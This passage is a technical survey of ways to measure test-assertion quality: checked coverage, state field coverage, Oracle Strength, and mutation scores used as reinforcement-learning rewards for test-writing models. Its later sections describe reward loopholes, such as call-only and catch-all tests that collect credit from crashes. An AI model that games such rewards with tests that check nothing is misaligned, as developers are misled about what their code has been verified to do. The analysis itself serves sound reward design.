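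The tests covered 1,480 statements. The table shows how many of these each method reported as unchecked, and how well the tests killed the mutants in those statements.

| Method | Statements reported as unchecked | Median mutation score of those statements | Median time per class |
|---|---|---|---|
| Dynamic slicing | 459 (31%) | 76% | 4.6 minutes |
| Observational slicing | 583 (39%) | 50% | 1 hour 39 minutes |
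| Deleting single statements | 67 (5%) | 32% | 20 seconds |

Maton and colleagues found a median mutation score of 76% for statements that were classified as unchecked using dynamic slicing, so the tests often detected changes to those statements. Some of the kills may have been crashes, because the study used PIT's ordinary mutation score, which counts crashes as kills.

The methods also disagreed about which statements were unchecked. Maton and colleagues measured the overlap between two methods' lists as the number of statements on both lists divided by the number on at least one. The overlap was 21% for dynamic and observational slicing, 9% for observational slicing and single deletions, and 6% for dynamic slicing and single deletions.

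These percentages partly depend on the lengths of the lists. A list of 67 statements can't overlap by more than 11% with a list of 583, so 9% is close to the maximum. If the percentages describe all 30 classes together, observational slicing also reported roughly 54 of the 67 pseudo-tested statements, but dynamic slicing reported only about 30. Checked coverage would then have counted as checked more than half of the statements that someone could delete without any test failing.

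Maton and colleagues recommend starting with single deletions, because they are fast and point to the code with the lowest mutation scores. The link to mutation scores is partly built in, since deleting a statement is itself a kind of mutation. If the tests still pass without a statement, they will probably also pass after smaller changes to it. The method is not much faster than mutation testing, as PIT took about as long on the same classes. Its main benefit is giving a developer a short list of places to look.

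Observational slicing was impractical for whole projects. One class took more than four days.

Both deletion methods also count crashes. The observational slicer keeps a line if deleting it causes an unhandled exception or stops the program from compiling. Similarly, a statement counts as required if deleting it makes the test fail in any way. In the call-only test of `average`, `total = 0` is required even though the test checks nothing, because without that line Python raises an error when the loop tries to add to a variable that doesn't exist.

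This may explain some of the disagreement with dynamic slicing. In one class, `HashedListAdaptor`, Slicer4J found that none of the 26 covered statements influenced an assertion, yet deleting any one of them made a test fail. Slicer4J may have missed these influences, or the tests may have crashed. Maton and colleagues didn't record how the tests failed.

### Counting the fields that assertions read

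Other measures are based on the program's data instead of its statements. Ken Koster and David Kao proposed the first of these, state coverage, in 2007. It is the share of a program's outputs and side effects that the tests check. Schuler and Zeller point out that adding a test can lower the score, because a new input may produce more outputs that need checking.

*State Field Coverage* (Molina, Aguirre and Gorla, 2025) avoids this by counting fields, the variables stored in an object, because an object has the same fields whatever the input. State field coverage is the share of those fields that the assertions can read, directly or through the methods they call. A tool can calculate it from the source code without running any tests.

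Their example is Java's `LinkedList`, which stores a list as a chain of nodes. The list has fields for its size, first node and last node, and each node has fields for its item, next node and previous node. A check can read a node's field once or repeatedly along the whole chain, so each of the three node fields counts twice. Together with the list's own three fields, that makes nine things to cover.

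An assertion that the list is empty reads only the size, so it covers one of the nine, or 11.1%. A more thorough check counts the nodes by following the chain and compares the count with the recorded size. It reads the size, the first node and the next node, and follows the "next" field repeatedly, so it covers four of the nine, or 44.4%.

Molina and colleagues tested whether checks that read more fields also kill more mutants. The correlation was 0.54 for 273 general rules about data structures, such as "this list contains no loops", and about 0.45 for ordinary tests from Java projects. Crashes probably inflate these results less than they inflate those of most studies, because the mutation scores for the ordinary tests exclude mutants that threw an exception before the assertion ran.

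Within most projects the correlation was above 0.96, but this is weaker evidence than it seems. Molina and colleagues calculated it by gradually adding tests to a suite. Both measures rise as a suite grows, so they would be strongly correlated even if reading more fields did little to help find faults.

A better experiment compared ways of ordering tests, using only tests with similar statement coverage. Among the first 10% of tests chosen, those selected for state field coverage detected mutants sooner than a random selection in eight of ten projects. With all the tests included, they did so in six. Molina and colleagues also compared orderings on 27 real bugs, without controlling for statement coverage. Ordering the tests by state field coverage exposed 17 of the bugs sooner than a random order and the other ten later.

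The measure took an average of 1.4 hours per project, compared with 20 hours for mutation testing. Checked coverage took 5.6 hours on the six projects where the tool worked.

Its main weakness is that it ignores returned values, so an assertion that checks only what a method returns scores zero, however precise it is. The measure therefore can't assess any test of `average`, which has no fields. It also doesn't account for how an assertion uses a field, so comparing a list's size with itself would count as covering the size.

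Checked coverage can also help to choose tests. Koitz-Hristov, Stracke and Wotawa (2022) built a tool that shrinks Java test suites by removing tests that add nothing to a coverage measure, and compared checked coverage with line and method coverage for this task. In a follow-up, *On the suitability of checked coverage and genetic parameter tuning*, Koitz-Hristov, Sterner and colleagues (2024) looked for good settings for a genetic algorithm that selects the tests. A suite reduced strictly by checked coverage would lose every test without assertions, including the Jaxen test, which does serve a purpose.

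### Five tests of the same function

The table compares three of these measures on one function, `average`, which has six statements and eight mutants. A statement is required if deleting it makes the test crash, run forever or fail an assertion.

| Test | Checked coverage | Required statements | Raw mutation score |
|---|---|---|---|
| Calls `average([2, 4, 6])` and ignores the result | 0% | 50% | 37.5% |
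| Compares the result with a second, identical call | 100% | 50% | 37.5% |
| Asserts that the result isn't `None` | 100% | 67% | 50% |
| Asserts that the result is 4 | 100% | 100% | 87.5% |
| Also asserts that the result with `skip=1` is 5 | 100% | 100% | 100% |

Checked coverage detects the missing assertion in the first test but gives the other four full scores. Deleting statements also exposes the assertion that can't fail and the one that accepts any number, but it doesn't reveal that the fourth test never sets `skip`. Only the mutation score distinguishes the last two tests. However, crashes and endless loops give the first two tests substantial scores under both deletion and mutation, even though those tests can't detect any wrong result.

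Checked coverage and the mutation score have different weaknesses, so comparing them can help. If checked coverage is much higher than the mutation score, the assertions may be weak. Schuler and Zeller suggest this explanation for Jaxen, which has 63% checked coverage and a 48% mutation score, and for the barcode library Barbecue, which has 22% and 6%.

If the mutation score is much higher than checked coverage, many of the kills may be incidental. For example, XStream has a mutation score of 72% and checked coverage of 28%, and 65% of its kills come from implicit checks. But the tool also failed to track many influences in XStream, which would produce the same gap even if the assertions were good. The two scores alone aren't enough to distinguish these explanations.

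## Counting only the kills made by assertions

A more direct way to separate weak assertions from incidental kills is to check how each mutant died and give credit only when an assertion failed. Shi and colleagues do this in BlindSpotEval, a framework for judging tests that language models write for Java functions. Its Oracle Strength measure scores the assertions, while its other measures score a test's inputs and how well it exercises the function's branches.

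### How Oracle Strength works

Oracle Strength covers the values a function returns and the exceptions it throws. Shi and colleagues call each one an obligation, because a good test should check it. For each obligation, their tool makes one mutant that changes only that value or exception type.

| Original behaviour | What the mutant does |
|---|---|
| Returns true or false | Returns the opposite |
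| Returns a whole number | Adds 1, or swaps 0 and 1 |
| Returns text | Returns altered or empty text |
| Returns a collection | Swaps an empty collection for one with a single item, or the reverse |
| Returns an object that the tool can build | Returns one built from default values |
| Returns any other object | Returns null |
| Throws an exception | Throws a different type of exception |

Most of these mutants let the function finish and return a wrong value, which a test could check. Ordinary mutants, such as the changed loop condition in `average`, often crash before the function returns.

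The rules don't cover every function. For fractions, the tool changes only constants written in the code, so a Java version of `average` that returned a calculated fraction would have no mutant to score. If the function rounded its result to a whole number, the mutant would return 5 instead of 4 for [2, 4, 6]. A test asserting that the result is 4 would catch this, but one asserting only that it is positive would not.

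The tool then runs the test on each mutant and scores the outcome.

| Outcome | Score |
|---|---|
| An assertion fails, or a check on a mock fails | 1 |
| The test passes | 0 |
| Any other exception escapes from the test | 0 |
| The run times out, or the mutant doesn't compile | Left out |
| The original test never reaches the obligation | Left out |

If *n* obligations remain and *s*ᵢ is the score for obligation *i*, then

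> Oracle Strength = (*s*₁ + *s*₂ + … + *s*ₙ) / *n*

Suppose a test reaches five obligations. Its assertions catch three of the mutants, it crashes on another and it misses the last. Its score is 3/5, or 0.6. If it had timed out instead of crashing, the score would be 3/4, or 0.75.

Leaving out unreached obligations keeps the score focused on assertions, but a test scores 1 if it reaches only one obligation and checks it, however much of the function it ignores. When Canedo left out mutants that no test reached, one suite's mutation score rose from 26.09% to 41.38% with the same tests. Shi and colleagues therefore report the number of obligations alongside the scores, and their branch measure lowers a test's score for code it doesn't reach.

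Mutants that change the type of an exception need a special rule. Suppose `average` raises a ValueError for an empty list, and a test calls `average([])` inside a `try` statement that catches only ValueError. If a mutant raises a TypeError instead, the exception escapes and ends the test. This would normally score zero, but Shi and colleagues count it as an assertion kill because the test catches the original exception and not the replacement. A test that catches every exception scores zero. If the original type is very broad, such as Java's `Exception`, any test that catches it also catches the replacement, so Shi and colleagues leave such cases out of the headline score.

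This rule can credit a weak test. If `average` stopped raising an exception for an empty list, the `try` block would finish and the test would pass. BlindSpotEval checks for this problem separately in its branch measure, by deleting the statement that throws the exception.

In Java, `fail()` raises an AssertionError, so a test that calls it inside a block that catches AssertionError can pass even when the check fails. Shi and colleagues give these checks no credit and count them separately.

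Mohsin, Kim and colleagues (2026), in *Teaching Agents to Code Reliably*, use a similar criterion to train a model that writes tests. A faulty version of the program counts as detected only if an assertion fails, so the model earns nothing for a test that triggers an uncaught error.

### Scores for tests written by language models

Shi and colleagues asked four models (GPT-5.4, Gemini-3.6-flash, Gemma-4-31B and Qwen3-Coder-30B) to write tests for 895 complex Java functions. They used four prompting strategies:

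- asking for the tests directly;
- asking for a plan first;
- planning, then giving the model one round of feedback on surviving mutants;
- using Panta, a tool that generates tests and repairs them.

This produced 14,320 tests, of which 10,329 ran successfully and were not placeholders. Only 6,682, fewer than half of the total, could contribute to Oracle Strength. These tests had 17,944 obligations, of which 13,256 were reached and had a usable mutant. Assertions caught 10,859 of those mutants, or 82%.

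| What the mutant changed | Oracle Strength |
|---|---|
| True-or-false values | 0.899 |
| Enumerated values and class names | 0.868 |
| Text | 0.862 |
| Objects | 0.800 |
| Numbers | 0.781 |
| Collections | 0.710 |
| All returned values | 0.842 |
| Exceptions | 0.625 |

The average score for object mutants was 0.800, but the score depended heavily on what the mutant returned. When it returned an object rebuilt with default field values, assertions caught only 53 of 163 changes (0.325). When it returned null in place of an object that the tool couldn't build, they caught 1,339 of 1,620 (0.827). Assertions were much better at detecting a missing object than one with the wrong contents. Null replacements dominate the average because they made up most of the object mutants.

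Exceptions scored lower than returned values partly because some tests accept any exception, so they can't tell the original type from its replacement.

These scores cover only usable tests. Qwen3-Coder-30B failed to produce a usable test 65% of the time, compared with 13% to 18% for the other models, so it contributed much less to the averages.

To check the method, two authors independently examined 100 cases. Their agreement, corrected for chance, was 0.94 out of a maximum of 1 on whether the mutants were valid, and 0.87 on whether the tool had classified the outcomes correctly. This suggests that the rules are clear enough to apply consistently, but the agreement doesn't measure the tool's accuracy.

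### Why the gap with PIT doesn't measure crashes

Shi and colleagues also compare PIT's kill rates with their own scores for branches, which likewise exclude incidental kills. PIT's rates are much higher for most kinds of code, but crashes may not explain the difference.

| Part of the function | BlindSpotEval's branch score | PIT's kill rate | Share that PIT could mutate |
|---|---|---|---|
| `if` | 0.448 | 0.927 | 0.930 |
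| `else if` | 0.519 | 0.948 | 0.953 |
| Conditional expression | 0.520 | 0.933 | 0.931 |
| `case` in a `switch` | 0.440 | 0.591 | 0.593 |
| `default` in a `switch` | 0.312 | 0.449 | 0.447 |
| `catch` block | 0.100 | 0.445 | 0.453 |

But the two columns of scores are calculated differently. BlindSpotEval forces each condition to be true and then false, and gives half credit if the tests catch only one of the changes. The PIT-based rate gives full credit if the tests kill any mutant of that condition. If the tests caught exactly one change for every condition, the BlindSpotEval score would be 50% and the PIT-based rate would be 100%, even if nothing crashed.

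BlindSpotEval and PIT also cover different code. BlindSpotEval made usable mutants for 85% of `catch` blocks and PIT for only 45%, and the blocks that PIT could mutate may have been easier to test.

In every row, PIT's kill rate is also within one percentage point of the share it could mutate. Such a close match would be unlikely if the kill rate depended mainly on the tests, which suggests that the rate largely reflects where PIT makes mutants.

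Crashes may still account for part of the gap, but Shi and colleagues don't report how many kills they rejected as incidental. Rahman and colleagues traced 26.3% of kills to exceptions alone, which is a better guide to how much crashes add.

### Kills that are hard to classify

Any assertion-based score depends on recording the reason for each kill correctly. *GateTruth* (2026), which examines tests for digital circuit designs, originally included two other kinds of kill in a rate meant to measure only simulation tests: mutants that failed to compile and mutants that broke a formally stated property. After the correction, 46 of 60 test sets reached the required 95%, down from 49.

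A reviewer also found that the software didn't check that the original design passed the tests before running them on the mutants. If the file of hidden tests was missing, every mutant would fail with the same setup error and the kill rate would be 100%. Classifying kills is therefore pointless unless the tests first pass on the original program.

Tests that expect an exception often cause difficulty, because many programs throw exceptions on purpose. In *Assessing Exception Handling Testing Practices in Open-Source Libraries*, Lima, Rocha and colleagues (2021) counted 725 `throw` statements in the Java library Commons Collections alone. Across 27 libraries, the developers' tests caught 68% of 12,331 mutants in exception-handling code.

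Suppose a test requires `average([])` to raise a ZeroDivisionError, as the original does. Four of the eight mutants fail this test. The one that multiplies instead of dividing and the one that returns `None` both return a value without raising an exception. The other two raise the wrong exception, an IndexError or a TypeError.

The number of assertion kills then depends on the test framework:

- Python's unittest raises an AssertionError if no exception occurs but lets a wrong exception through, which gives two assertion kills.
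- pytest also lets a wrong exception through, and it reports a missing exception with its own `Failed` type, so a tool that looks only for AssertionError would count none.
- JUnit's `assertThrows` raises an AssertionError in both situations, so the same rule would count all four.

All four kills should count, because the test states which exception it expects. A tool therefore needs to recognise these checks instead of relying on the final exception type. The opposite mistake is to accept any failure as the expected one. *Four Ways to Forge a Bundle My Own Verifier Calls Clean* (Hill, 2026) describes a check that treated any nonzero exit code as proof that a program had correctly rejected bad input. A crashing program also returns a nonzero exit code, so it could pass the check.

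Assertions inside the program can also distort the count. If `average` rejects a negative `skip` with an `assert` statement instead of a ValueError, a tool can credit an assertion kill to a test that checks nothing. The tool therefore has to examine where the error came from as well as its type.

An exception can also interrupt a good assertion. The test `assert round(average([2, 4, 6])) == 4` checks the answer, but on the mutant that returns `None`, Python raises a TypeError inside `round` before it can make the comparison. Shi and colleagues' rule would give the test no credit for this kill. The same thing can happen in Java when an assertion calls a method on a returned object that the mutant has replaced with null, so their object score may be too low.

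Other mutants, such as the one that sets `total` to `None`, crash before the test has a value to check, so no assertion about the answer can kill them. Leaving them out of the score would avoid this problem, but the tool would need a way to identify them.

### Turning a crash into a failed assertion

An assertion-only score also has a simple loophole. The following test catches any exception that `average` raises and then fails an assertion.

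```python
def test_average():
    try:
        average([2, 4, 6])
    except Exception:
        assert False
```

This catch-all test never checks the answer. It turns the IndexError and the TypeError into assertion failures, while the endless loop still times out, so its assertion-only score is two out of eight mutants, or 25%. A test asserting that the result isn't `None` does check something about the answer, but it scores only 12.5%.

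Checking where the error came from doesn't close the loophole, because the assertion is in the test. Shi and colleagues' rule about hidden failures doesn't apply either, because this test reports its failure.

People can write such tests without trying to cheat. JUnit's `assertDoesNotThrow`, which turns any exception into a failed assertion, is a reasonable way to state that code shouldn't crash, but it doesn't check what the code returns.

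Oracle Strength is less vulnerable to this trick because most of its mutants return a wrong value without crashing. But a Java test could still call a harmless method on a returned object, catch any exception and then call `fail()`. That test would kill every mutant that returned null to it, without checking what the object contained.

### Subtracting the kills that any call would make

Another approach is to ignore how a mutant died and ask whether a test that only calls the function would also have killed it. Let *M* be the total number of mutants, *K* the number that the submitted suite kills, and *S* the number that a fixed call-only test kills. The corrected score is

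> (*K* − *S*) / (*M* − *S*)

This formula is an illustration, not an established measure, and no study has tested it for grading submitted tests. For `average`, the fixed test calls `average([2, 4, 6])` and kills three of the eight mutants, so five remain.

| Submitted test | Raw score | Assertion-only score | Corrected score |
|---|---|---|---|
| Call-only | 37.5% | 0% | 0 of 5, or 0% |
| Catch-all | 37.5% | 25% | 0 of 5, or 0% |
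| Asserts that the result isn't `None` | 50% | 12.5% | 1 of 5, or 20% |
| Asserts that the result is 4 | 87.5% | 50% | 4 of 5, or 80% |
| Also asserts that the result with `skip=1` is 5 | 100% | 62.5% | 5 of 5, or 100% |

The catch-all test gains nothing, and the best test can reach 100% because the formula also removes the three crashing or looping mutants from the denominator. *Tratto* makes a similar correction by subtracting the mutation score without assertions from the score with them, but it still divides by all mutants, so even the best test of `average` would score only 62.5%.

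Researchers use this kind of baseline to compare tools that write assertions. *TOGLL* (2024), which presents one such tool, ran EvoSuite's tests without assertions and removed the mutants that those runs killed. Of the 69,793 mutants that the tests covered, EvoSuite's assertions then killed 15,985 and TOGLL's killed 13,318, or 83% as many.

Applying the formula to the figures in *Neural-Based Test Oracle Generation* lowers EvoSuite's score from 59% to 32% and TOGA's from about 53% to 22%. The gap between them grows from six percentage points to ten.

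The same paper found a similar problem with real bugs. An earlier study had credited TOGA with detecting 57 bugs, but 38 of them raised uncaught exceptions, so the tests' calls alone would have exposed them. TOGA's assertions caught 14, and its checks for expected exceptions caught the other five.

Without a baseline score for the calls alone, readers can't easily judge how much better one set of assertions is than another. Konstantinou, Degiovanni and Papadakis (2024) compared assertions from language models with EvoSuite's on the same calls, using PIT's raw score, in *Can we find bugs using LLM-generated oracles?* In one comparison, GPT-3.5-turbo's assertions scored 19.92% and EvoSuite's 17.56%, a relative difference of 13%. If the calls alone had killed 10% of the mutants, the model's assertions would have killed 31% more than EvoSuite's. The paper doesn't report the calls' kills separately,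 so the true difference is unknown.

Indirect evidence also suggests that removing easy mutants makes the remaining kills more informative. Kim and colleagues removed mutants that die whenever some harder mutant dies. These include any mutant that dies whenever its function is called, because a test can't kill the function's other mutants without calling it. Using only tests that failed, their neural network then ranked 136 real bugs first, up from 85 with all mutants. Keeping all mutants but counting only assertion kills had given 121. However, they also removed many mutants that a test would miss if it only called the function, and they were locating bugs rather than grading tests.

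### Choosing the baseline test

Calculating *S* by deleting the assertions from the submitted test would let whoever writes the test control the baseline, though it might seem fairer because the baseline would use the same inputs.

In the catch-all test, replacing `assert False` with `pass` leaves code that catches every exception and does nothing. The stripped test then kills only the mutant that loops forever, so *S* falls from three to one. The corrected score becomes (3 − 1) / (8 − 1), or 29%, which again counts the two kills caused by exceptions.

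If the asserting test makes its call inside the assertion, removing the assertion also removes the call, so *S* falls to zero and the corrected score returns to the raw 87.5%. The baseline in *TOGLL* avoids this problem because EvoSuite had already written the calls and the tools being compared added only the assertions.

A smaller problem with a fixed baseline is that the score can be negative if the submitted test uses different inputs. For example, a call-only test with [5] kills only two mutants, one fewer than the baseline, so the formula gives −1/5. A grader can fix this by running the baseline test alongside every submitted suite, so that *K* always includes the baseline's kills.

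A useful assertion can raise the corrected score, but so can an input that makes more mutants crash. For example, the call `average([2, 4, 6], skip=-3)` runs without an error on the original and returns 4, because Python accepts negative list positions. On the mutant that changes `len(xs) - skip` to `len(xs) + skip`, the same call divides by zero. A test that makes this call and ignores the result therefore kills four mutants and gets a corrected score of 20%.

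Also requiring an assertion kill would reduce this test's score to zero, but adding the catch-all code would bring it back to 20%. A grader could include the new call in the baseline, but *S* would then cover only the crashes that someone had thought to look for. Generating many baseline calls with a fuzzer would catch more of them but leave fewer mutants to score. If the baseline killed every mutant, the formula would divide zero by zero.

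## Mutation scores as rewards for models that write tests

Several groups now train language models to write tests and base the reward on how many mutants the tests kill, so a flaw in the score can affect what the models learn to write.

### From a test to a reward

In reinforcement learning, a model produces an answer, a program scores it, and training makes high-scoring answers more likely. When the answer is a test suite, a round of training works roughly like this:

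1. The model reads a function and writes several test suites for it.
2. A program runs the tests on the reference program, which it takes to be correct, and discards or penalises any test that fails.
3. It runs the remaining tests on the mutants and turns the kills into a reward.
4. Training makes the suites that scored above the group's average more likely and the others less likely.

The second step excludes tests that always fail, which would kill every mutant. *Adversarial Test-Hardening for AI-Written Code* (2026) uses a strict version that requires a test to pass twice on the original code before its kills count.

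A test that raises an error on purpose, or one that asserts that the average of 2, 4 and 6 is 5, fails on the original `average` and earns no reward. But the call-only test passes because `average([2, 4, 6])` runs normally on the original, and the test then kills three of the eight mutants.

Huang, Harman and colleagues (2026), in *Ockhamareto*, use a simple formula for the quality of a suite:

> reward = 0.2 × share of tests that pass on the reference program + 0.8 × mutation score

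The table applies this formula to suites with one test each. It assumes that crashes and timeouts count as kills, and that a test that fails on the reference program earns no kills.

| Test | Reward | Reward if only assertion kills counted |
|---|---|---|
| Always raises an error | 0 | 0 |
| Asserts that the result is 5 | 0 | 0 |
| Calls `average([2, 4, 6])` and ignores the result | 0.5 | 0.2 |
| Asserts that the result isn't `None` | 0.6 | 0.3 |
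| Asserts that the result is 4 | 0.9 | 0.6 |

Even when crashes count as kills, a model gets the highest reward by asserting the correct value. But if it often gets the value wrong, the call-only test has a higher average reward. If the model is right with probability *p*, asserting an exact value gets 0.9*p* on average, while the call-only test always gets 0.5, so the assertion is worthwhile only if *p* is above 56%. If only assertion kills counted, the threshold would fall to 33%. It would stay above zero because the call-only test would still get 0.2 for passing.

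The threshold is lower for a suite with several tests. Adding an asserting test to a suite that already has the call-only test raises the reward from 0.5 to 0.9 if the answer is right and lowers it to 0.4 if it is wrong. Adding the test therefore raises the expected reward if *p* is above 20%.

Comparing suites within a group also limits the effect of easy crashes. A kill that every suite makes raises the average as much as it raises each reward, so it doesn't influence training. But suppose three of four suites assert a wrong answer and get a reward of 0, while the fourth only calls the function and gets 0.5. The average is 0.125, so training favours the fourth suite. If training drifts towards tests without assertions, the drift will probably start with functions whose results are hard to predict.

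### How MIST-RL and Ockhamareto reward kills

Zhu, Wang and colleagues (2026), in *MIST-RL*, reward each test only for mutants that the earlier tests in the suite missed.

| What the test does | Reward |
|---|---|
| Fails on the reference program | −1 or −10 |
| Passes there but kills no new mutants | −0.5 × e^(*t*/10), where *t* is the test's position in the suite |
| Passes there and kills new mutants | 0.05 × assertion quality + β × value of the new kills |

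The paper is inconsistent about some of these numbers. The penalty for failing on the reference program is −1 in the list of settings and −10 in a later appendix, and β is 3 in one place and 1 in another. The paper also defines the value of the kills in two ways. In the main text, each kill has a weight that depends on how complex the changed code is, while in the detailed algorithm, the value is the number of new kills times (1 + *M*/100), where *M* is the total number of mutants.

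The quality term directly rewards good assertions, such as exact comparisons, but it has a small weight and applies only if the test also kills a new mutant.

The first of Ockhamareto's two additions to its basic formula is a bonus of 0.15 to 0.30 for suites that are short for their quality. A suite misses the bonus if another suite in its group is at least as good with no more tests, and is either better or shorter. A suite that gives up quality to be shorter can still earn the bonus, because a longer suite can never rule out a shorter one, although Huang and colleagues write that such a suite earns none. For example, a suite containing only the call-only test would get the bonus unless another one-test suite did better.

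The second addition gives each test separate credit for the mutants it is the first to kill. If the call-only test runs first, it gets credit for three of the eight mutants and the asserting test gets credit for four, so training rewards them almost equally. If the asserting test runs first, it gets credit for seven and the call-only test gets none.

### Crashes and timeouts in the two systems

Neither paper states whether a crash or a timeout counts as a kill.

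| | MIST-RL | Ockhamareto |
|---|---|---|
| Source of mutants | Its own Python tool | Cosmic Ray |
| What counts as a kill | The test fails on the mutant | The test fails on the mutant |
| Uncaught exceptions | No rule stated | No rule stated |
| Timeouts | No rule stated | No rule stated |

The question matters because both tools make changes that can crash or hang a program. MIST-RL changes `<` to `<=`, which makes `average` read past the end of the list. It also changes `+=` to `-=`, which in the line `i += 1` makes the loop run backwards through the list until Python raises an IndexError. Some of the mutants for Ockhamareto replace `break` with `continue`, which can make a loop run forever.

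MIST-RL's algorithm doesn't make clear whether a crash counts as killing a mutant. It penalises any result other than a pass on the reference program, but on a mutant it looks specifically for the result "FAIL". The tests use Python's unittest, which separates failures from errors, so crashes wouldn't count as kills if the code kept that distinction. It probably doesn't, because Zhu and colleagues treat runtime errors and failed assertions on the reference program as the same kind of failure.

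Ockhamareto records each pair of mutant and test only as killed, passed or not run. Huang and colleagues acknowledge that any test that runs the changed line will catch some of the mutants. They also leave coverage out of the reward because a model could raise it with assertions such as `f(x) is not None`. But that same assertion earns half of the mutation score on the `average` function, and three of its four kills are incidental.

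### The "vulnerable" mutants in MIST-RL

MIST-RL may reward incidental kills more heavily than its formula suggests. To save time, it calculates the reward only on a preselected set of "vulnerable" mutants, which Zhu and colleagues define as those that either make the reference program fail or are easily killed in a smoke test. A smoke test normally runs the code only to see whether it breaks, much like the call-only test.

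The first half of the definition is unclear, because a mutant is a separate copy of the reference program and can't make the original fail. It may refer to mutants that fail the benchmark's own tests. The set would then include most of the mutants that any test can kill, and the filter would change little. If the set instead contains mainly mutants that a smoke test kills, assertions would add almost nothing to the reward.

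The table shows the difference for `average`, with β set to 3 and the small quality term left out. Crashes and timeouts count as kills. The last row shows the opposite filter, which, like the baseline correction, would remove the mutants that a smoke test kills.

| Mutants used for the reward | Call-only test | Asserting test |
|---|---|---|
| All eight | 9.7 | 22.7 |
| Only the three that a smoke test kills | 9.7 | 9.7 |
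| Only the other five | −0.6 | 13.0 |

The reading in the second row would defeat the purpose of MIST-RL, which is to reward tests for catching subtle faults, so the code may not work that way. But under either reading, the easily killed mutants still count toward the reward.

### Requiring an assertion or an expected output

Mohsin and colleagues avoid the problem by giving credit only when an assertion fails. Their model repairs a bug and writes a test for its own repair. The software then makes faulty versions of the repair, some with fixed rules and some with a second language model, and checks which ones the test catches. A correct repair earns 3 points, and the test can earn up to 1.5 more.

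The catch-all test would still get credit under this rule, because it turns crashes into failed assertions. But the model also loses half a point whenever a wrong repair passes its test, which would often happen with a test that checks no results.

Another approach is to let the model write only an input and the expected output, such as `[2, 4, 6]` and `4`. A fixed program then runs the code under test on that input and compares the result with the expected output, so the model can't leave out the comparison, weaken it to "isn't `None`", or use the code under test to calculate the expected output.

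Xu, Zhang and colleagues (2026), in *Two-Stage Reinforcement Learning for Sound and Adversarial Test Generation in Code LLMs*, use this format. Their model writes both programs and tests, and its own recent failed programs take the place of mutants. In the second stage of training, a pair earns a reward of 1 if it meets three conditions:

- The reference program returns the expected output.
- The wrong program doesn't return it.
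- The pair isn't copied from the examples in the problem.

*ATGen* (2025) sets the first two of these conditions as its goals.

A program that crashes or never finishes doesn't return the expected output, so it meets the second condition. Xu and colleagues use only wrong programs that can run, but a program that runs on most inputs can still crash on the test's input.

These incidental kills do less harm than those of a call-only test, because the pair always includes a correct expected output. But they can still reward poorly chosen inputs. For example, the average of [0, 0, 0] is obviously 0, but on this input subtracting gives the same result as adding, and multiplying gives the same result as dividing, so two more mutants survive.

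| Input and expected output | Raw mutation score | Assertion-only score |
|---|---|---|
| [2, 4, 6] and 4 | 87.5% | 50% |
| [0, 0, 0] and 0 | 62.5% | 25% |

The reward for the easy input is 71% of the reward for the better one when crashes and timeouts count as kills, but half when they don't. Using the raw score as the reward would therefore give a model that predicts outputs poorly a stronger incentive to choose easy inputs.

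Xu and colleagues have the model write only one pair per request. They suspect that a reward for several pairs at once, such as the number of correct ones, would be too easy to exploit.

### Predicting kills and reporting them back to the model

Running every test on every mutant is slow, so *RM -RF* (Bruches, Grebenkin and colleagues, 2026) trains a model to predict from the code alone whether a new test will run correctly, increase coverage and increase the mutation score. The training labels come from the mutation tools PIT for Java, mutpy for Python and go-mutesting for Go. The predictions therefore inherit each tool's rules about crashes, including PIT's practice of counting them as kills.

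The best version of the predictor scored 0.69 on average and 0.63 for predicting an increase in the mutation score, where 1 is perfect. It classified 27% of the tests written by Gemini-2.5-Flash as useful, but running them showed that only 8% were. If developers used it as a reward, training could therefore also favour tests that it wrongly classifies as useful. Bruches and colleagues hadn't yet used it in reinforcement learning.

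Other systems put mutation results in the prompt and leave the model unchanged. *Mutation-Guided Unit Test Generation with a Large Language Model* (Wang, Xu and colleagues, 2025) presents MUTGEN, which tells Llama-3.3 which mutants PIT marked as killed, survived or not covered, then asks for better tests. MUTGEN reached mutation scores of 89.5% and 89.1% on two sets of Java functions.

MUTGEN doesn't train the model, so the model can't drift, but a crash can still hide a missing assertion. PIT marks the crashing mutant as killed, and the prompt gives the model no reason to check the result. This does little harm if other mutants in the same code return wrong values. For example, four of the five mutants of `average` that survive the call-only test would lead the model to add an assertion.

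Wang and colleagues also found a case where incidental kills were rare. Tests for one Java function ran every line and branch but killed only 4% of its mutants. A reward based on the raw score would have been close to zero for those tests.

*Test vs Mutant* (2026) uses one language model to write tests and a second to write mutants. Each mutant may change only one line, partly to avoid code that doesn't compile.

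### Whether training drifts towards crashes

No published study seems to have recorded how the shares of assertion kills and incidental kills change during training. The risk of a drift toward incidental kills is an inference from the scoring rules and from studies of human-written test suites, which kept 54% of their kills when their assertions were removed.

In the most relevant experiment, Mohsin and colleagues trained one version of their model with crashes counted as detections and compared it with the normal version, trained with only failed assertions counted. The table also includes a version with no reward for tests. Precision is the share of correct repairs among those the model's tests accepted.

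| What earned a reward | Bugs fixed at the first attempt | Precision |
|---|---|---|
| Correct repairs only | 39.6% | 28.5% |
| Correct repairs and tests, with crashes counted | 39.6% | 33.0% |
| Correct repairs and tests, with only failed assertions counted | 43.0% | 41.7% |

Rewarding the model for its tests helped it fix more bugs only when crashes didn't count. The difference of 3.4 percentage points is about nine of the 270 bugs, so chance may explain part of it. The drop in precision is larger and suggests that the model trained when crashes counted wrote tests that were worse at detecting wrong repairs.

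This shows that counting crashes as kills in the reward can make the trained model worse, but it doesn't show that the model's tests relied more on crashes. With the normal reward, the median number of assertions per test rose from 0 to 11. Mohsin and colleagues don't report the median for the model trained with crashes counted, or how many of that model's kills were incidental.

Results from Ockhamareto suggest that its model didn't drift far. Huang and colleagues trained the same 4-billion-parameter model with several rewards, including their own version of MIST-RL, and tested it on 2,126 Python functions.

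| Training | Mutation score | Statement coverage | Score as a share of coverage | Tests that pass on the reference program |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 14.5% | 21.6% | 67% | 27.6% |
| Basic formula only | 18.9% | 31.0% | 61% | 42.0% |
| MIST-RL | 31.3% | 49.1% | 64% | 72.7% |
| Ockhamareto | 49.9% | 63.1% | 79% | 68.8% |

If the model had switched to tests without assertions, coverage should have risen much faster than the mutation score. In the earlier studies, such tests killed only a quarter to two fifths of the mutants they reached. Ockhamareto's mutation score is 79% of its coverage, so many of its tests probably check results. The comparison is rough, because the two percentages count different things. On another benchmark, the mutation score is even higher than the coverage.

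The pass rates in the last column support the same conclusion. A call-only test with valid input always passes on the reference program, so a model that wrote mostly such tests would have a pass rate near 100%. Ockhamareto's is 68.8%, or 60.1% for a 27-billion-parameter model. Some of the failures may come from invalid code, but many are probably assertions with wrong expected values.

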